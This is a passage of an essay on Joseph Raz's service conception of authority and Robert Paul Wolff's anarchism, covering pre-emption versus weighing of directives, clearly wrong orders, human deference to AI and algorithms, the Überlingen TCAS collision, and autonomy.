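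Coordination is a different case, because people can't achieve it just by each judging well. Every skipper in a fishing village has reason to let the fish breed, but one who stays in harbour alone loses his catch and saves hardly any fish. The harbour board can help by closing the fishery in May, even if its members know less about fish than any of the skippers. If the skippers accept the decision, each of them can do something he already had reason to do but couldn't do by himself.

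Wolff's passenger on the sinking ship also cared about coordination, but she got into the lifeboat without obeying anyone. A skipper could likewise stay ashore in May simply because the other boats are staying ashore. Raz's account requires more. If the skipper is convinced that April would be a better month, treating the board's decision as binding means he has to stop acting on that conviction before he knows what the others will do. If every skipper kept to his own theory of when fish spawn, there would be no closure to join. The exclusionary reason therefore matters when a scheme is starting. Once the whole fleet is complying, it is harder to see what that reason adds, and Wolff's description of the skipper's motives may be just as good.

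An authority can usually coordinate people only if they pay attention to it, but Raz argues in *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish translation of his 2006 article, that an authority can be legitimate without being effective. He suggests that the legitimate government of Poland in 1940 was arguably the one in exile in London, which had no power over the people living in Poland. Its legitimacy still depended on something other than merit, namely recognition by most Poles and several other countries.

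Raz also notes that deciding what to do can take time and money or cause a good deal of anxiety. People may have better uses for their time and money. A shopper who could eventually work out which of forty food additives were safe still has reason to let an agency do it, if the agency does it about as well.

### Spouses and careers

None of these advantages is enough if people should decide the matter for themselves. Suppose that a woman's parents, who are excellent judges of character, choose a husband for her, and that she would be somewhat happier with him than with the man she would pick. The normal justification thesis may well hold, since she has strong reason to want a happy marriage. But the independence condition fails if it matters more that she choose her own husband than that she choose the best one.

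Career choices raise a further difficulty. Suppose a school counsellor, who predicts very accurately which jobs people will be good at, tells a student to become an engineer, but the student wants to play the cello. The counsellor may be right about the student's talents, but a career will be worthwhile for him partly because he commits to it. Kirby explains that, for Raz, autonomous people partly define what is valuable for themselves by taking up projects, causes and relationships. If so, some of the student's reasons don't exist until he has chosen, so the counsellor can't track them in advance.

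In both examples the person can ask for advice and still make their own decision. The student can study the counsellor's predictions, and the woman can ask her parents what they think of her fiancé. The condition protects them from having someone else's word replace their judgement.

Raz's independence condition gives no formula for deciding which matters belong to the individual. It depends on whether deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, so the answer can change with the stakes. Closely related questions can also have different answers. A medical board that decides who is qualified to operate may have authority over an aspiring surgeon on that question, but it would have no authority to order a reluctant student to become a surgeon because the country was short of surgeons and he had steady hands.

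People will disagree about which matters they should decide for themselves and which an authority may decide for them, and those who think of marriage as an alliance between families will draw the line differently. Raz would say that some of them are mistaken. Kirby points out that Raz derives all reasons for action from what is good, and counts personal autonomy as one aspect of a good life. Other reasons can therefore outweigh autonomy, and someone who valued it much less than Raz did would let authorities decide much more.

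### Authority in pieces

Whether an authority binds someone depends on the person and the subject, because the conditions compare what the authority would achieve with what that person would achieve otherwise. Most people would do better to follow the government's rules on the safety of medicines than to rely on their own opinions. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist might not, and if she wouldn't, those rules have no authority over her. The government's rules on brakes could still bind her, since she may know nothing about cars. Someone who has spent his life beside a river may likewise be free of the government's authority over how to look after its banks, though an engineer who moved there last year is not.

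Expertise exempts people from an authority's directives only where expertise is what the authority contributes. The best driver in the country has no better claim than anyone else to choose which side of the road to drive on. Similarly, if seeing the pharmacologist ignore the safety rules would make her colleagues lose confidence in the rules, she has a reason to comply even though the rules themselves don't bind her.

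This makes authority hard to apply in practice, because officials can't examine every citizen to find out who is exempt from what, and the people most confident in their expertise don't always have it. An overconfident amateur is still bound, since the conditions depend on how well he would do and not on how confident he is, but he is unlikely to believe that he is bound. Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them, although Placani (2021) doubts that anyone can feasibly meet this requirement.

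### Why there is no general duty to obey the law

Legal systems normally claim authority over everyone in their territory, with only the exemptions that the law itself sets. If authority varies with people's knowledge and circumstances, few if any states have all the authority they claim, and there is no general duty to obey the law just because it is the law. Raz accepts this consequence. He thinks political authorities probably have less authority than many or all of them claim, and less than people generally believe.

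Raz acknowledges that he must then explain why people think authority extends so much further than it does, a point that H. L. A. Hart made to him in private. He replies that a smaller error needs less explanation. Wolff has to say that nearly everyone who ever believed in a legitimate state was mistaken, while Raz has to say only that they exaggerated its authority. This gives Raz's account some advantage, although he doesn't treat popular belief as decisive. He grants that a widely used concept might apply to nothing, as would happen if all authority had to come from God and there were no divine authority.

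Raz, like Wolff, thinks people can have good reasons to do what the law says even when their rulers have no legitimacy, so denying a general duty to obey doesn't leave people free to break any law they like. He notes that people often cite the need for stability and the protection of interests already acquired.

He also separates obedience from the obligations people have as members of a political community. A citizen may have a duty to vote, or to protest when her country commits an injustice, and neither duty need involve obeying a law. Someone who takes and eats a neighbour's apple may have broken the law, but has probably done the political community no harm.

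### The small part that consent plays

A reader might suspect that the arbitrator example assumes what Raz wants to prove. The owner and the builder agreed to abide by the ruling, and that agreement seems the obvious reason it binds them, but few people ever agreed to be governed.

Raz gives consent a much smaller role than this. According to Kirby, Raz holds that neither consent to an authority nor respect for it can generally justify authority that the service conception doesn't already justify. He sees both mainly as ways of expressing an attitude. If the climber agrees to obey a guide who can't tell firm snow from rotten snow, her agreement doesn't improve his judgement, and following him would still lead her to act less well on the reasons she has.

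The arbitrator's case can be read the same way. The owner and the builder need a decision that will end their quarrel, and only someone they have both accepted can provide one. Their agreement helps make his ruling useful, much as the skippers' recognition makes the harbour board useful. If he takes a bribe, their agreement doesn't oblige them to accept his ruling.

In a few marginal cases, though, consent or respect can matter in its own right. Suppose a village council falls just short of the standard because the residents would manage some of its business very slightly better without it. If their loyalty to the council is itself a valuable part of village life, that value may be enough to "tip the balance", a phrase of Raz's that Kirby quotes, but it can't make up for a council that manages everything badly.

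This means that Wolff, surprisingly, gives consent more weight than Raz does. Wolff thought that people who promise to obey a government give it a right to command them, however much autonomy they forfeit. On Raz's account, an incompetent government that had no authority over them before they promised could still have none afterwards.

In 2006 Raz wrote that he had tried to make his theory exhaustive but had no argument that nothing else could make someone an authority. Kirby presents Raz's conditions as necessary and sufficient, subject to some "principled exceptions", but Raz later said that they are not always sufficient. By then he was answering critics of the normal justification thesis, including Stephen Darwall. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) examines Darwall's counterexample and Raz's reply. If the conditions are not always sufficient, someone could satisfy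 them all and be well worth following without having any right to be obeyed.

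## Must a directive replace one's own judgement, or only count alongside it?

Raz's pre-emption thesis holds that a legitimate directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons. On a milder view, the directive only counts alongside them. A climber whose guide orders her to turn back could treat the order as a weighty reason, perhaps her weightiest, and add it to what she can see of the snow herself. She would usually obey, but would keep climbing if her other evidence was strong enough. She can avoid counting the same evidence twice by allowing for the guide having looked at the same snow. Calculation can partly settle which policy would serve her better.

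### A hundred decisions

Suppose that on a hundred occasions the climber and the guide each judge separately whether to go on or turn back. One answer is right each time, and neither is likelier in advance. The guide is right 90% of the time and the climber 70%. Their errors are independent, so a day on which he is wrong is no more likely than any other to be a day on which she is wrong. On average, the hundred days divide like this:

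| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He is right | 63 | 27 |
| He is wrong | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 66 days, and on those days it doesn't matter whose judgement she follows, even on the three when both are wrong. They disagree on the other 34, and he is right on 27 of them.

If she always follows him, she makes the right choice on 90 days. If she overrides him whenever they disagree, she makes the right choice on 70, the same as she would without a guide. As a compromise, she might override him on a random half of the days when they disagree. On average, she would then gain 3.5 days on which he was wrong and lose 13.5 on which he was right, leaving her with 80.

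More generally, let *a* be the authority's accuracy, *s* the subject's accuracy, and *f* the fraction of disagreements in which she overrides at random. Her accuracy is then

*a* − *f*(*a* − *s*).

If their errors are independent, the authority alone is right in *a*(1 − *s*) of all decisions, and the subject alone in *s*(1 − *a*). The difference, *a* − *s*, is the accuracy she loses by overriding the authority every time. If she overrides it in a random fraction of decisions, she loses that fraction of *a* − *s*. Correlated errors would change how often the two disagree, but the difference would still be *a* − *s*. So while the authority is more accurate than she is, each random override lowers her expected accuracy.

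The climber thinks the guide is wrong on all 34 days when they disagree, so that belief doesn't help her choose when to override him. She gains a day each time she overrides him and is right, and loses one each time she is wrong, so she comes out ahead only if she is right in more than half the cases she picks. Across all their disagreements she is right about one time in five, so she needs some way of telling in advance when she is likely to be right.

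Sometimes she can identify a kind of decision that she judges better than the guide does. Suppose that ten of the hundred decisions depend on whether her bad knee can stand another hour of descent, and that she gets nine of these right and the guide gets six. (To keep the same totals, he must get 84 of the other ninety right, and she 61.) If she decides about the knee and follows him on everything else, she scores 93. The formula also holds within those ten decisions, but there *s* is greater than *a*, so overriding helps. Raz can easily accept this, since he thinks authority varies with the subject matter, and on his view the guide has no authority over decisions about her knee.

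### What careful weighing recommends

Now suppose the climber correctly weighs the guide's opinion against her own. His opinion supports his answer by odds of 9 to 1, and hers supports the opposite answer by 7 to 3. The combined odds are 27 to 7 for his answer, so when they disagree he has about a 79% chance of being right. She should therefore follow him on all 34 days when they disagree, which gives her a score of 90. In this simple case, weighing and replacement recommend the same act every time, so the climber's results give no reason to prefer one to the other. They show only that people do worse when they give their own opinion too much weight.

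The two methods do differ in how confident they leave the climber. If she weighs her own opinion alongside the guide's, she is 79% sure of the guide's answer when they disagree and about 95% sure when they agree. If she ignores her own opinion, she is 90% sure in both cases, so she has less idea of when to radio for a second opinion.

Raz applied pre-emption to belief as well as action. He thought that a person should let expert advice pre-empt her own assessment of the evidence. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, doubts that this can work, because Raz classed pre-emptive reasons as second-order reasons and McMyler doesn't see how there could be second-order reasons for belief. But the climber can treat belief and action differently. She can be only 79% sure that the guide is right and still do exactly what he says.

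Weighing and replacement give different results when her confidence varies from day to day. Suppose she is certain and correct on ten days, and right two-thirds of the time on the other ninety. On her own, she is still right on 70 days out of 100. If the guide is 90% accurate throughout and she weighs his advice correctly, she overrides him only when she is more than 90% sure. She therefore decides for herself on the ten days, follows him on the rest, and is right on 91 days, compared with 90 if she always follows him.

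But suppose she feels certain on 30 days and is right on only 24 of them. If she trusts that feeling, she gets 24 of those days right and 63 of the rest, for a total of 87, which is fewer than if she had always obeyed. So weighing a directive alongside one's own judgement works better than letting it replace that judgement only for people who can tell when they know better than the authority.

Adam Perry, in *Plainly Wrong*, argues that replacing one's own judgement with an authority's is at least as good as weighing the two in every case. He adapts Raz's track-record argument. The two policies differ, Perry says, only where the authority's opinion carries too little weight to change what a person would have done alone. Since her record is worse than the authority's, she would have done better to defer in those cases.

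But her record is worse only on average, and these are the cases in which her own evidence seemed strongest. On the ten days when the climber was rightly certain, her record was perfect. Perry's argument therefore depends on whether people's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

Noam Gur (2018), in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, draws on psychology to argue that laws often couldn't guide conduct adequately if people merely weighed them against their other reasons. People tend to overrate their own abilities, favour conclusions that suit them and give too much weight to immediate rewards. They also notice such biases more readily in others than in themselves, so a driver who tries to allow for her own overconfidence will probably allow too little. Gur also rejects Raz's view that directives should replace one's own judgement, though this argument seems to support it.

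### Orders that are clearly wrong

Suppose a water company's engineers order the keeper of a reservoir to open the sluice at six every evening, because a full reservoir would put too much strain on the dam. They know far more about dams than he does. One evening at six, children are paddling in the channel below, so he obviously shouldn't open the sluice.

Gur bases his objection on cases like this one. Competent authorities sometimes make mistakes, and even a good rule can require something terrible in circumstances its makers didn't foresee. Some of the resulting orders are so gravely and obviously wrong that a decent person must disobey them, and nobody can list them all in advance. A follower of Raz could say that orders to do something terrible aren't binding, but the keeper can tell whether an order requires something terrible only by weighing the reasons for and against obeying it,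 including those the order was supposed to stop him acting on.

In *The Challenge and Possible Replies*, a chapter of the same book, Gur considers two replies. One is that the engineers have no authority to require this. The other is that they do, but their order doesn't exclude the reason for disobeying. He argues that no other reply is possible. Raz said things that support both.

The first reply concerns jurisdiction. Raz thought an authority can be limited in the acts it may regulate and in the reasons it may rely on. The engineers have no say over how the keeper votes, and they may not set the time of opening to suit a friend who fishes downstream. But opening the sluice at six is within their jurisdiction, and they chose the time for a proper reason. In *Lack of Authority*, Gur argues that neither Raz's conditions of legitimacy nor limits on jurisdiction and procedure can guarantee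 that such cases won't arise. *The Limits of Razian Authority* defends Raz against the charge that his theory can't make sense of substantive limits on authority, but concedes that he set them out "reluctantly and equivocally".

A simpler limit would be that directives don't bind when they are clearly wrong. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz declined to say whether authority is limited in this way, but he explained how it could be, by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. If every price on a long restaurant bill is in whole pounds except for one coffee at £2.50, a total in whole pounds is clearly wrong, though perhaps by only 50p. Another total might be wrong by hundreds of pounds without anyone being able to tell until they add up the bill again. People can notice a clear mistake without redoing the authority's work, so they could disregard clearly mistaken directives and still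 get most of the benefit of having an authority.

This handles the sluice case quite well, because the keeper only has to look at the channel. It works less well for orders that are clearly but trivially wrong. If the engineers tell him to record the water level twice on the same form, he should probably just do it. So whether he may disobey depends on how bad the mistake is as well as how obvious it is, and he has to weigh reasons again to judge how bad it is.

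The second reply is that the order excludes only some reasons, just as the arbitrator's ruling left the homeowner free to put off paying when her child fell ill. Fives (2023), in *On the Pluralist Critique of Authority*, defends Raz partly by pointing out that he explicitly allowed some reasons to defeat a directive. The engineers considered strain on the dam when they chose six o'clock, but not children in the channel, so the keeper is free to act on the children's presence.

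But the engineers were presumably worried about the dam because of the people who live below it. If they considered the danger to people downstream, then they seem to have already considered the children's safety, and the order excludes it. If instead an order excludes only the particular facts its makers had in mind, almost anyone can escape almost any order by finding a fact its makers missed. Raz needs a line between the two, and it is hard to see how to draw it without asking how much the new fact matters.

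Adam Perry offers a different solution, which he developed for courts of appeal. An English appeal court normally accepts a trial judge's findings of fact, since the judge heard the witnesses, but it must reject a finding that is "plainly wrong". One of his examples is the *Ikarian Reefer*, a ship insured for three million dollars, which ran aground off Sierra Leone in 1985. The trial judge believed the master, an experienced captain, who said he had thought the ship was in deep water and had hit floating logs. The Court of Appeal had not seen the master give evidence, but it was convinced that the ship had been scuttled. It thought he must have known how close he was to the shoals when he steered towards them.

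On Perry's account, the appeal judges couldn't rationally believe both that the trial judge was better placed to settle the question and that he had got it wrong, so they had to give up whichever belief they were less sure of. Perry takes a more extreme example from Linda Zagzebski, the main defender of replacement in matters of belief. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you would stop regarding the doctor as an authority on pills rather than weigh the advice against your other evidence.

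This lets people reject outrageous directives without treating every directive as open to debate. The climber who weighs does something similar when she compares her confidence with the guide's accuracy. The main difference is how sure she has to be before disobeying. If she is 99% sure that the guide judges snow better than she does, Perry's rule requires her to be even surer that today's order is mistaken, whereas under weighing she need only be more than 90% sure. The stricter rule would make her miss a few good decisions if her confidence is reliable, and would prevent many bad ones if it isn't.

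Gur's own proposal also lies between weighing and replacement. He thinks that when a legal system is reasonably just and competent, people have reason to adopt a law-abiding attitude. Someone with this attitude is disposed to comply without reconsidering the merits each time she meets a rule, but the disposition can give way when complying would mean doing something terrible. Stephen Perry had reached a related conclusion earlier, in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (1989). He saw exclusionary reasons as one strategy for people who are unsure what they ought to do, and argued that some second-order strategies let them keep considering the underlying reasons.

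### Do exclusionary reasons exist?

Other critics doubt that orders ever give exclusionary reasons. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, separates three things an exclusionary reason might do. It might give Jeremy, the soldier whose officer orders him to take a tradesman's van, a reason not to be motivated by the tradesman's hardship, which is what Raz always meant. It might instead stop the hardship from counting at all towards whether taking the van is right, or give Jeremy a reason to stop thinking about the question.

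Moore thinks orders do none of these things. The officer wants the van and doesn't care which considerations move Jeremy to bring it, so an obligation to obey is an obligation to act, whatever the motive. In Moore's view, people are wrong to talk, as they often do, as if an order made the hardship irrelevant. The tradesman still loses a day's work, and that counts against taking the van even if something else outweighs it. Moore illustrates this with a comparison Raz suggested to him in a discussion of moral rules. Someone standing in front of a dam sees no water until it comes over the top, but all the water behind the dam has helped to raise the level.

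Moore does find the third sense useful for understanding expert advice and people's own decisions. If Ann decided about an investment when she was fresh, she may have good reason not to reopen the question when she is tired. Raz objected that she could harmlessly go through the arguments again for amusement, as long as she didn't act on them. Moore replies that Ann only has reason to avoid reconsidering the matter with a view to changing her mind.

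Moore's most awkward point for Raz, about the double-counting argument, is that counting a reason twice can be a mistake only if one is adding up the reasons that make an act right. Pre-emption then seems to require that the excluded reasons stop counting, which is the second sense, the one Raz had rejected. In an unpublished 2021 paper, Raz decided to "remain non-committal" on whether exclusionary reasons are the best explanation of pre-emption. He could still hold that directives replace reasons, but he no longer insisted on his explanation of how they do so.

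Daniel Whiting objects to second-order reasons in general. According to Himma's summary in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024), Whiting argues that people can't choose which reasons they act for. A man can decide to visit his rich aunt, but he can't simply decide to visit her out of affection instead of hope for an inheritance. Raz might answer that people can control what moves them indirectly. Ann, for example, can leave the investment papers in their envelope. But then she seems to have an ordinary reason to do that.

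Himma accepts that the concept of an exclusionary reason is coherent but thinks nobody ever needs it to decide what to do. When Ann turns down the investment, one could simply say that she weighs the risk of a bad decision against the chance of a good bargain and finds the risk greater.

Fives replies that excluding and outweighing have different effects. A red light would stop working as a law if drivers could decide each time whether it was safer to go. Some critics answer that drivers should treat the light *as if* it excluded their own judgement, because the roads are safer when everyone does. The figures about the climber may justify no more than that. They support a policy of not acting on her own opinion over a certain range of decisions, whether or not a special kind of reason lies behind it. They don't show that she would breach a duty by abandoning the policy.

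### Weighing the output of an AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether people should replace their own reasons with the output of an AI system that is more accurate than they are. He grants that the track-record argument seems especially strong here, since a system built for one task can be very accurate and doesn't get tired. But he thinks the usual objections to replacement are also stronger. An authority may have overlooked something the user knows, and an AI system's impressive record encourages people to assume that it has already taken everything into account. A human expert's errors may show in hesitation or an incoherent explanation, whereas an AI system's errors can be harder to spot. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis may be left with no reasoning at all.

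Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the system's output is one weighty reason among the user's others. In practice, he says, users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations: when the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when a human expert or another system of comparable reliability disagrees, and when the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. In an example of the last situation, a radiologist whose software reports a probable tumour may know from old notes, which the software never received, that a surgeon left a patch in that spot.

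He thinks this would keep experts alert and slow the loss of their skills. It also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, since somebody has to notice when one of the exceptions applies.

Lange's view is close to replacement, although he presents it as an alternative. A radiologist who reads a scan differently from the system, but has no new information and no other expert on her side, meets none of Lange's four conditions, so she should defer. Her opinion then has no more influence on the outcome than it would on Raz's view. The first two conditions resemble Raz's limits on where an authority is legitimate, and the last resembles his point that a directive excludes only the reasons the authority was meant to assess. The last condition therefore has the same weakness as Raz's point, which is that people who want to overrule a system can nearly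 always think of something it may not have accounted for.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested how well American bail judges choose when to override an algorithm. These judges decide whether defendants go free before trial, and they could see the algorithm's recommendation and depart from it. Cases reached them more or less at random, so the economists could compare judges and estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They could then check whether each judge's overrides improved on the algorithm's predictions of pretrial misconduct.

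When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did not beat it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to very striking events.

The climber would recognise both groups. Most judges could not tell when they knew better, while a few had found a class of cases in which they did. A judge can't easily tell which group she is in, and those who shouldn't override presumably feel about as confident as those who should. A rule against overriding would have improved most judges' predictions and made the best judges' worse. The study measures only how well judges predicted misconduct, however. A judge might release a slightly riskier defendant because he has a sick child at home. That might count as a worse prediction,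 but it wouldn't show that she was wrong to release him.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a likely cause of bad overrides. In their online experiment, people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI system's predictions. They gave those predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and less because they distrusted the AI. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who could still see its prediction. This is a kind of replacement, but somebody uses data to set its boundaries beforehand, so nobody has to rely on feeling certain in the moment.

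### Climb or descend

Aviation has had such a rule for over twenty years. Most airliners carry TCAS, a traffic collision avoidance system, which uses signals from nearby aircraft to work out whether any is dangerously close to the plane's path. If two equipped aircraft are converging, their units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS is automated, but it applies fixed rules that engineers wrote and tested, and it doesn't learn.

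On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his order without knowing what instructions TCAS had given either crew. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The German investigators found that the rules and manuals on what to do when TCAS and a controller conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory.

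The Russian crew had to choose between two authorities, and choosing the controller was not absurd. His plan might well have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level, but its crew was obeying TCAS. The figures about the climber don't include this kind of harm. A climber who ignores her guide loses the benefit of his accuracy but doesn't make his advice any worse, whereas a crew that ignores TCAS can make the instruction given to the other crew deadly. If each crew weighed the instruction against its own view of the situation, neither could count on what the other would do.

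International Civil Aviation Organization rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction at once, even when a controller has told them to do something else. The one exception is that they must not follow it if doing so would endanger the aircraft. The exception mostly covers things that TCAS can't detect, such as a wing about to stall. It doesn't cover a pilot's belief that he can see the other plane and knows a better way round it, since at night he may be looking at the wrong one.

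## Does Raz save the autonomy that Wolff was defending?

Wolff could accept every figure about the climber and her guide and still object to obedience. He cared about who makes the final decision, and if she obeys, the guide makes it, whether the guide is accurate or incompetent.

Raz replied to this objection in his 1979 essay "Legitimate Authority". In a passage Kirby quotes, he described autonomy as the "right and duty to act on one's judgment" of what one ought to do, all things considered. He agreed that reason never justifies giving up one's autonomy, but denied that obeying an authority means giving it up.

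### All things considered

The climber looks at the snow, the sky and the time, and concludes that, on the merits, the party should go on. But she also knows that she misreads snow more often than the guide does. When she takes this into account, she may conclude that she ought to turn back because he has ordered it. She would then be acting against her own judgement if she went on. On Raz's view, a person has to consider exclusionary reasons too, and a valid one can justify her in setting aside her view of the merits.

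Raz thought anarchists had simply assumed that an autonomous person decides every issue on its merits. He believed people can exercise their autonomy wisely by realising that on certain matters they would do best to follow somebody else. In 2006 he compared authority with other means people use to act well, such as advice and technical instruments. A hiker in fog may feel certain that north is to her left when her compass shows it is behind her. If she follows the compass, she is relying on her own judgement that compasses are more trustworthy than feelings in fog. Raz says that a person's "ultimate self-reliance" survives obedience in the same way, because she uses her own judgement to identify the authority.

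This is a good answer to the charge that obedience is irrational, but it doesn't excuse every kind of obedience. A recruit might decide to follow his commander in everything and never think about it again. He acted on his own judgement when he enlisted, but years later he may have no view about whether he should still be following anyone. If people have a standing duty to act on their own judgement, as Raz's wording suggests, one good decision doesn't fulfil it.

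### A principle of rationality

Raz called his claim the principle of autonomy, but added in a footnote that it was a principle of rationality, not a moral one. Kirby finds the principle curious. Raz never argued for it or worked out its implications, and as far as Kirby can tell, Raz never stated it again in later accounts of the service conception.

It also differs from personal autonomy, which other values can outweigh. A woman may sign on to a cargo ship for two years, with a captain deciding when she sleeps and when she goes ashore, because the wages will pay for her son's operation. She will have less say over the course of her life during those years, and the sacrifice may well be justified. But she hasn't acted against her judgement of what she ought to do all things considered. Under the 1979 principle, nothing could justify acting against that judgement.

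Wolff's moral autonomy is different again because he regarded it as a moral obligation. Showing that the climber is rational to turn back may therefore not show that she has met it. Raz could reply that "all things considered" includes moral considerations. If the climber really had a duty to decide about the snow herself, that duty would be one of the reasons she had to consider. The answer then depends on whether she has such a duty, and the principle of autonomy can't settle that. Noam Gur, in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, describes Raz as answering Wolff on Wolff's own terms. The footnote makes this a little doubtful, since Wolff was defending a moral obligation and Raz a requirement of reason.

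### Does the climber obey the guide?

Wolff can reply that the climber follows the guide because following him works, so she is treating him as a useful fact about her situation, much as Wolff's passenger treated the ship's captain. She would ignore him if his judgement failed. A hiker lets her compass override her sense of direction, but nobody thinks the compass has authority over her. If the guide's role is the same as the compass's, Raz has shown only that a reasonable person will often do what somebody else says, which Wolff never denied.

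Raz would then be in the company of theorists who reduce practical authority to expertise, and whom Ehrenberg also counts as philosophical anarchists.

Turner (2014), in *A Sheep in Wolff's Clothing*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, accepts that authority as Raz describes it is compatible with autonomy. But Turner argues that it isn't practical authority, since it gives nobody a right to rule, and proposes that practical authority also requires subjects to promise to obey. Wolff would probably object, as he did to similar promises, that this one restores authority by sacrificing autonomy.

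*Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) is harsher, arguing that Raz's conception of legitimate authority doesn't fit a plausible conception of rationality or autonomy. It also argues that the need to solve coordination problems, even in a wide sense, doesn't show that people need an authority of Raz's kind. If so, the skippers who want to close their fishery in May might manage without one.

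On Raz's account, the guide does differ from a compass in one respect, because a climber who ignores a legitimate authority breaches a duty, whereas a hiker who throws away her compass is merely foolish. Wolff would ask where that duty comes from, and the guide's usefulness doesn't obviously explain it.

But the rejoinder's claim that the climber isn't obeying is weaker. She turned back because the guide said so, which is Wolff's own test of obedience, and she would have gone on if he had told her to. She has a further reason for giving his word so much weight, but so did the man who lost his case before Wolff's arbitration board. He had voted for its principles, and Wolff still said that the board had authority over him. By the same reasoning, the climber can have her own reasons for following the guide and still be obeying him.

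So Raz hasn't simply changed the subject, but he defends only some of the obedience that people practise. His service conception doesn't support a soldier who obeys officers because of their rank and would think it insolent to ask whether they deserve obedience.

### Giving up one kind of autonomy for another

Gur argues that even if Raz's account meets Wolff's challenge, it doesn't entirely remove the tension between authority and autonomy, because it relies on a "balancing act" in which one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another.

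A self-governing person thinks through practical questions for herself and also decides whom to trust. The climber has thought carefully about whom to follow, so she has stopped thinking for herself about when to turn back. That seems a good exchange, and the next one might be too. But someone could leave her route to a guide, her diet to a doctor, her savings to an adviser and her conscience to a priest, with good reason each time, and end up deciding hardly anything except whom to follow. By the 1979 principle she has lost nothing, since she acted on her own judgement throughout, while on a balancing view she has lost something each time, even if every exchange was worth making.

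The two abilities also depend on each other. The climber can recognise a bad guide partly because she knows something about snow, which she learnt by making decisions on it. After ten seasons of deferring to a guide, she may be slower to notice that his judgement is getting worse.

Gur connects the puzzle with the real dangers of hierarchies by quoting Stanley Milgram, the psychologist whose volunteers gave what they took to be painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Milgram considered the "disappearance of a sense of responsibility" the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority. Raz's argument shows that obedient people can keep judging whether they should obey, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

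Even a complete refutation of Wolff would do little to justify the authority of states. Gur distinguishes a priori anarchists like Wolff, who think the idea of justified authority is unsound, from a posteriori anarchists like A. John Simmons, who are unconvinced by the arguments so far offered for a general duty to obey the law. Raz opposed a priori anarchism, but he also denied that there is a general duty to obey the law, so Gur classes him as a moderate a posteriori anarchist.

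### Must subjects know who has authority?

If a person remains self-reliant because her own judgement picks out the authority, it matters whether she is able to judge. Suppose a traveller reaches a port during an epidemic and finds two offices issuing opposite quarantine orders, one run by epidemiologists and the other by charlatans. She cannot tell which is which, so if she follows the epidemiologists, she does so by luck.

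When Raz revised the service conception in 2006, he included a knowability condition, which requires that subjects be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. If they can't, he says, there is no authority over the matter. The epidemiologists would therefore have no authority over the traveller, however good their orders were. Raz thinks that how much people should be ready to inquire depends on how important the matter is.

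Kirby asks why Raz needs this condition. Authority is supposed to help people conform to their reasons, and they can do that without believing that anyone has authority over them. A walker who stays off a crumbling cliff for fear of a fine is as safe as one who trusts the warden. Kirby suggests that Raz had in mind people who are trying to act as reason requires and who use authority to help them do so. Fear of a fine doesn't help the walker judge what to do. On this reading, the condition protects the self-reliance that Raz had promised.

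### The cockfighter

Raz also wanted governments to have authority over people who will never accept that authority. As a perfectionist, he thought governments may act on true views about what is good even when citizens dispute them. Suppose a government bans cockfighting because it holds, correctly, that the birds' suffering matters more than the tradition. A breeder whose family has fought cocks for generations thinks the suffering counts for nothing. He reads the arguments, talks to his opponents, thinks hard, and becomes surer. On Raz's view, the breeder has reason to stop regardless of what he believes, and he would conform to that reason better by following the law than by relying on his own judgment.

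Kirby presents Raz with a dilemma about people like the breeder. If authority requires its subjects to believe reliably that it is legitimate, the ban has no authority over him. He keeps his self-reliance, but the government loses its authority over the people whose conduct it most needs to change. If authority requires no such belief, the ban can bind him along with everyone else. But he then has a duty to submit to a decision that he rejects after careful inquiry, and Raz can no longer say that authority leaves people's self-reliance intact.

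Raz's writings support both answers. His remarks on self-reliance and knowability suggest that the breeder is free of the ban. In "Disagreement in Politics" (1998), however, he says that Nazis and religious extremists are part of the reason others think governments have authority: "They are the people we need a government to control." In "Government by Consent" he says that governments tell their subjects that the law binds them whether or not they agree with it.

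Perhaps the breeder needn't believe in the government's authority, as long as he could come to believe in it by inquiring, with help from people who understand the matter better. But he has already inquired, and Kirby observes that on questions like abortion and animal rights, sustained inquiry has only entrenched disagreement. And if inquiry did lead everyone to agree, Raz's theory would lose its point, because a government that relied only on reasons all its citizens could accept would have just as much authority as a perfectionist one.

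Raz also says that people of normal capacities can in principle understand any justified principle. If "normal" means average, a government with true beliefs would lack authority whenever most people were mistaken, which a perfectionist has no obvious reason to accept. If it means "able to see the truth on this question", the requirement is empty, because a government could meet it even if no citizen had that ability.

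The words "in principle" don't help much either. Kirby imagines that Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state, was right about politics, and that the philosopher John Rawls studied the question at length and remained unconvinced. One could say Rawls was still capable of agreeing in principle, because he might have agreed if he had held different beliefs. By that standard, Kirby says, his own dog is also capable of agreeing, since it might agree with Nozick if it were a libertarian philosopher.

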